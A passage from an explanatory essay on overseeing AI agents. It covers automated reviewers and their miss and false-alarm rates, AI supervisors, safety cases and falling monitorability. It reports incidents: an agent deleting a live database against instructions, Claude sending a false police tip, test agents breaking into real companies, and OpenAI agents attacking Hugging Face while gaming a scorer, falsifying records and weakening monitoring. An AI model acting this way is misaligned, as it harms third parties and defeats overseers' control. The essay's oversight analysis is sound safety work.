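Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Overseers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's tester study used a similar method, and a hospital could do the same just as safely if it changed only the text on the screen. Planted requests would also make dangerous-looking prompts more common, which might help to keep people alert. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers might learn to recognize the planted requests instead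 of real dangers. The measurements are also rough, since a reviewer who misses 10 of 100 planted commands could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

They also recommend regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. These proposals draw on research into attention and automation, but their position paper doesn't test them with people who oversee agents. The last proposal seems especially sensible because the testers and most Claude Code users want the agent to finish, and every refusal delays their own work.

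Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when the automated reviewer is on. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Judging by the testers' record, a person would add little if the request to delete the patient records came after 50 other prompts that afternoon. The hospital network could instead send such requests to a database engineer who has no stake in the agent's task and no other prompts waiting, with a plain statement of what would be lost.

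## Do AI reviewers stop dangerous actions?

A database engineer who reads a handful of requests a day can't also read the other 4,000 actions the hospital agent takes, so something else has to flag the dangerous ones for her or block them. An AI model can read every command before it runs and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands that most human testers approved. The protection such a reviewer gives depends on which actions it misses and how often it blocks harmless ones.

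### How an automated reviewer decides

In March 2026 Anthropic described how this reviewer works in Claude Code's "auto mode". Most actions never reach it. The agent can freely read and search files, since that changes nothing, and edit files in its project folder, since users can check those edits later in the version history. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to the reviewer, a separate model that decides whether to allow each action before it runs.

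The exemption for edits makes sense for source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it. But if the dosing table were a file in the hospital agent's project folder, the agent could raise the dose for newborns without review, and nurses might use the new dose before anybody restored the old one.

The reviewer compares each action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, turning off logging and skipping safeguards on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block that, because the job might belong to somebody else.

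The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't sway it, or the results of the agent's tools. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach. But the supplier's email about the doubled concentration would reach the agent as a tool result, so without tool results the reviewer would see only an ordinary order.

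When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

### Seeing the danger but assuming consent

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude was trying to help but attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and let through 17% of the overreach cases.

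The reviewer missed about nine of the 52 cases (17%), so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they include no harm that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used the same cases to compare versions of the reviewer, which may make the final version look slightly better than it would on new cases.

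In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, though the request didn't mention one. In other cases the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

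An overseer might recognise a disaster without refusing it, contrary to the assumption behind the commonsense reply. Suppose a hospital administrator tells the agent to delete duplicate patient records, and the agent has mistaken every record for a duplicate. A reviewer could understand that the command deletes all the records and still allow it, because the administrator asked for a deletion.

Users seem to miss dangerous actions because they often don't read the command, whereas AI reviewers seem to miss them because they have to infer what the user wanted. For the few actions that would be catastrophic, it would be safer not to let the reviewer infer consent. The harness could require a person to confirm the exact action, including the number of records it would delete, regardless of what she had said earlier in the session.

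### What the error rates mean over a million actions

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The share of blocks that are justified is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

where d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 actions in a million are dangerous. The table applies Anthropic's rates to them. The reviewer has two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags, and Anthropic reported error rates for the filter alone as well.

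| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 0.1% | 2% |

The hospital agent takes a million actions in 250 days. With both stages, the reviewer raises 16 false alarms a day and makes a justified block about every three days. Only 2% of blocks are justified, but a blocked action is about 200 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, 17% of the same reviewer's blocks would be justified.

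In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The hospital network could instead send every blocked action to the database engineer. People in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds on each of the most informative prompts, and at that rate she could read the blocked actions in about nine minutes a day. But only about one in 49 would be dangerous, so she might get used to approving them. She would also never see the 17 dangerous actions that the reviewer had let through.

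Removing the slower check would stop about ten more dangerous actions but raise some 81,000 extra false alarms, or roughly 8,000 for each extra action stopped. That is far too many for a coding assistant whose typical overreach is to delete somebody's branch, but 8,000 needless retries might be well justified to stop an action that could destroy every patient record. The network could use the fast filter alone for commands that touch patient records or their backups, and both stages for everything else. If one action in 100 touches those records or backups, the filter would raise three or four false alarms a day on such commands.

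These figures assume that the reviewer misses catastrophic actions as often as other dangerous ones. It may catch more of them, since a command to delete every record is easier to recognise than most overreach, but 52 ordinary cases can't show that.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the network adds a second reviewer that also misses 17% of dangerous actions, and either reviewer can block an action. The share of dangerous actions that both miss is then m × c, where m is the first reviewer's miss rate and c is the share of its misses that the second reviewer also misses.

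If their errors are independent, c is 17% and about three dangerous actions in 100 get through. If c is 50%, eight or nine get through. If they make exactly the same errors, c is 100% and 17 get through, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. In any of these cases, the second reviewer may also raise more false alarms, up to double the total number of false alarms.

Two copies of one model with the same instructions will probably make many of the same errors. A different model might too, if it also interprets the user's vague request as consent. Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee much improvement either, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed.

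A better choice would be a second reviewer that can't make the first one's most common mistake. Anthropic tried a version that read only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions Anthropic compared, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, which makes it a poor reviewer for everyday work. It could be very useful as an additional check on a short list of irreversible actions, because it can't mistake wording in the user's request for consent.

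### Stepping in before an irreversible action

A reviewer can prevent a harmful action just by blocking it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors could also fix a failing task. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy document or two customers with the same name.

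Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, the supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far and what it was about to do. The supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another, but could intervene only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisor wasn't told which were which.

To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment the supervisor intervened, carried out the supervisor's action and let the agent continue alone. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeded in four of five attempts with the intervention and one of five without it, the supervisor scored +60 percentage points. The comparison keeps a supervisor from getting credit for a recovery the agent would have made anyway.

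| Supervisor | Stepped in, failing runs | Effect on success | Stepped in, succeeding runs | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
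| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They rarely caused a run that was going well to fail. Most of their unnecessary interventions replaced the agent's refund or email with another one, and the agent still completed the task.

All the failing runs came from three weaker agents and most of the successful runs came from a stronger one, so a supervisor might have done well just by recognising the agent's style. Canale and Soulis therefore added more successful runs by the weaker agents. Supervisors stepped in needlessly on 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs and 18% of the stronger agent's. If they had been relying on style, they would have stepped in more often on the weaker agents' runs.

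DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anybody can download, did about as well as the best supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol came last at live supervision, although it was among the best when the researchers showed it a complete run, told it that the run had failed and asked for one correction. On the same 62 runs, it scored +45.2 points in hindsight and +30.6 live. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent still had to make the important decision later and could get it wrong again. The three other supervisors that took both tests showed no clear difference between their hindsight and live scores. An organisation that chose its reviewer by how well it explains past accidents could therefore choose badly.

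The experiment involved unintentional mistakes by small models in one simulated shop, and its margins of error are about ten points either way. Failures were far more common than they would be in most workplaces. If ten runs in 1,000 were heading for failure, a supervisor with DeepSeek's rates would step in on all ten and on about 119 of the others. Unneeded interventions did little damage in the shop, but in a hospital a mistaken replacement action could hurt somebody. A reviewer there should probably only block actions and let staff choose better ones.

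### What developers can show about their oversight

A claim of effective oversight needs miss rates and false-alarm rates like these as evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one about its internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found no such rates.

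Google DeepMind based part of its argument on a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from severely harming a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as good at acting covertly as those people to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues objected that the safety case assumed this oversight worked without providing evidence. The safety case did not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who has the authority to stop it. It also didn't show that the layers of protection fail independently, so a single weakness might affect several of them.

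Barrett and colleagues point to disasters that began with a single change that people had accepted under ordinary oversight. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required skill at concealment. The CrowdStrike failure is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion they use as a threshold for severe harm.

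Barrett and colleagues criticize what Google DeepMind published, and the company may have better evidence internally. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to make a decision or meant it as research. Google DeepMind had listed several of the weaknesses itself, and Barrett and colleagues add that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

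Inside AI companies, the review may also come after the action. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. As of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their internal coding agents only after a session had ended. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, during which the hospital agent would take more than 80 actions.

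The same analysis describes how companies trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. That may be sensible for common errors, because a rule that never catches one is probably useless. But a rule against deleting every patient record could go decades without flagging anything and still be worth keeping.

### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

A reviewer's measured error rates may not hold for newer agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) call an agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report tests indicating that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

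One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one AI model typically monitors another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them. That text is useful for monitoring only if the model needs to write it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

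The companies report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant drop in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI also told the British prime minister, in a letter quoted in Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

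Losing the agent's written reasoning matters less when an action is obviously harmful. Anthropic's reviewer never reads that reasoning, and a command to delete every patient record looks the same whatever led the agent to it. The loss matters more for the dosing table, because if the agent raised the dose for newborns for a bad reason, its written reasoning might be the only place a monitor could discover that.

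AISI also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The model may not have believed that it was, and we can't tell from one test how often this happens elsewhere. Still, as with the Siren tests, such suspicion makes it harder to estimate how often agents attempt dangerous actions in real use. This problem affects a reviewer's miss rate less, because researchers can measure that rate on dangerous actions from real sessions, as Anthropic did, or on commands they plant. But real cases are scarce, and a miss rate for planted commands applies only to the dangers that researchers thought to plant.

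## Have agents in use done what their overseers would have refused?

In July 2025 a coding agent took an action similar to deleting the hospital network's patient records. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

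Lemkin had told the agent in advance not to take the action, but nothing in the harness enforced that instruction. Similarly, GPT-5.6 was able to delete users' home directories by accident because the users had given it full access.

### A false tip to the police

People usually notice a missing database quickly, but other harmful actions can go unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

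Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Nobody had to approve the tip before the model sent it.

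The tip failed to reach investigators only because the police website marked it as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. In AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the department calls the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers other actions on real websites, some run by federal, state and local agencies. In one test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Other models ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation,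 or accessed public data without paying the required fee.

Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic considers those actions much less serious than four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told to attack targets in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Nobody reviewed the attacks before they ran.

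Fortune (2026) reports that in one case Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude obtained and used. In another case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding by itself that this system was not part of the exercise.

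None of the organisations in the first three cases had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found those cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth case, from January, because it left out some tests that also had internet access. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

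Google had a similar problem in May 2026, when its Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Google said that Gemini stopped each time, but Raftari (2026) points out in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that it stopped only after it had gained access.

Prior approval might not have prevented these intrusions. A reviewer who believed the targets were simulated would have seen an agent doing what its test required. She would have been in the same position as the hospital engineer who trusts the status page and approves deleting the last good backup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that doesn't depend on this belief. If a model unexpectedly obtains internet access or aggressively tries to leave its test environment, an automated classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

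### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The tests were very hard, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In July 2026 they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

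Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

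No person had approved what the agents did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

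The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

People had several chances to step in earlier:

| Date (2026) | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
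| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious scanning, but the tests continued |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI removed their access, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation |
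| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran its automated reviewer on some of the agents' recorded work and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible, though OpenAI was checking its systems against an attack it had already studied.

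An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In May and June, people at OpenAI had warning signs, but those in charge of the response in July did not understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Three actions that did not happen

Anthropic has described three occasions when its automated reviewer stopped Claude Code during internal use. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role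 with full control over the company's cloud account.

The reviewer checked each action before it ran, so there was no harm. Claude then found a safer way to continue or asked the user. Anthropic did not say how many comparable actions got through, so the reviewer's 17% miss rate on real cases of overreach is a better guide to how often it fails.

### Which premises failed

The argument that an overseer's refusal prevents a catastrophe assumes that the overseer sees the action (premise 1), recognises the harm (2) and judges in time (3), and that the refusal binds (4). The table applies these premises to each case.

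| Case | Approval needed first? | When the user or developer noticed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database | No | Soon afterwards | The refusal did not bind (4) |
| False police tip | No | After 72 days | Nobody saw it (1) until it was too late to stop it (3) |
| Claude's break-ins | No | After up to seven months | Nobody was watching (1, 3), and a reviewer might have thought the targets were simulated (2) |
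| Hugging Face attack | No | After eight days, though staff had seen warning signs in May | Monitors were off (1), staff misread the signs (2), the alert came late (3) and agents regained access they had lost (4) |
| Three actions inside Anthropic | Yes, by an automated reviewer | Before they ran | None of the four |

No competent overseer in these cases read a plain description of the harmful action and approved it, so the incidents do little to undermine the claim that such an overseer would refuse. The most common failure was that no overseer was in a position to refuse. Putting somebody in that position may not be enough, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command shown to them in a prompt.

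Premise 5, that the agent carries its training over to new situations, looks weak in every row because each agent attempted the action despite any restraint it had learned. This was also true of the three actions inside Anthropic, where the other premises made up for the weakness.

In OpenAI's case, training may have made matters worse. The company reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents may well have learned that breaking out of bounds is rewarded, and carried that lesson over to new situations.

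### Mistakes, persistence or avoiding oversight?

The police tip looks like a mistake about what was allowed. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change this view. The form that Haiku 4.5 submitted too early also looks like a misunderstanding.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence". According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the company means that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is harder to excuse as ignorance, because an agent has to notice a restriction to work around it.

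Claude's break-ins fall in between, because the models had been told that everything was simulated but had evidence that it was not. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it keep working. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of its task. Newer models did better in recreations of these situations, but still took severely harmful actions about a third of the time.

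Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

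Some of the agents' behaviour suggests they were trying to avoid oversight. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and they worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none that tried.

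But the agents' reasons mostly concerned their scores. When they discussed falsifying records, they always aimed to fool the scoring program, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. They also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which would have given them away to anyone who read it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the attack, described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

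Persistence therefore explains most of this evidence better than a general wish to escape oversight. An agent with such a wish would avoid its overseers even when this did nothing for its task, and Wijk and colleagues report no clear example. They could have missed one, because they had too much material to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had also weakened some of its internal monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

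OpenAI is now rewarding agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. This could work well against persistence, but it would do much less about an agent that wanted to be free of its overseers.

The difference matters less to an overseer who has to stop an action today. A falsified record misleads a person as well as a scoring program, and Raftari notes that an agent can cause severe harm by pursuing a narrow goal without any hostile aim. The attack also resembles the worse of Christiano's two possibilities on a small scale, since the agents were trying to control how they would be scored.

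One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It could be the last if, as Christiano feared, agents learn from training to avoid the small offences that people catch.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

None of these incidents was catastrophic. Lemkin recovered his data, the police never followed up on the tip, and Hugging Face regained control of its servers. We can't tell from these incidents how an agent would behave if it had a real chance to do enormous, permanent harm.

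We also do not hear about every incident. According to press reports that Raftari cites, Google did not announce the Gemini break-ins at first because it judged they had done the companies no damage. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for the outside investigation of its agents. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Reporting may improve, since the White House now says companies must notify it of security incidents, according to an Axios report that AFP cites.

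The number of uneventful runs is also unknown, so nobody can turn the incidents into a reliable rate. Four break-ins in the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched would be about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which a break-in was hardly possible. The rate would be one in 2.3 million if we counted only the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan picked out for closer review.

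The figures for the Hugging Face attack vary even more. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part, but the 700 attackers were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The attackers also copied and encouraged one another, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions.

Most of the serious cases come from cybersecurity tests, where agents are told to attack something and often run without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Rates from these tests could therefore greatly overstate the danger in everyday use. A count of known incidents could understate it, because it leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.
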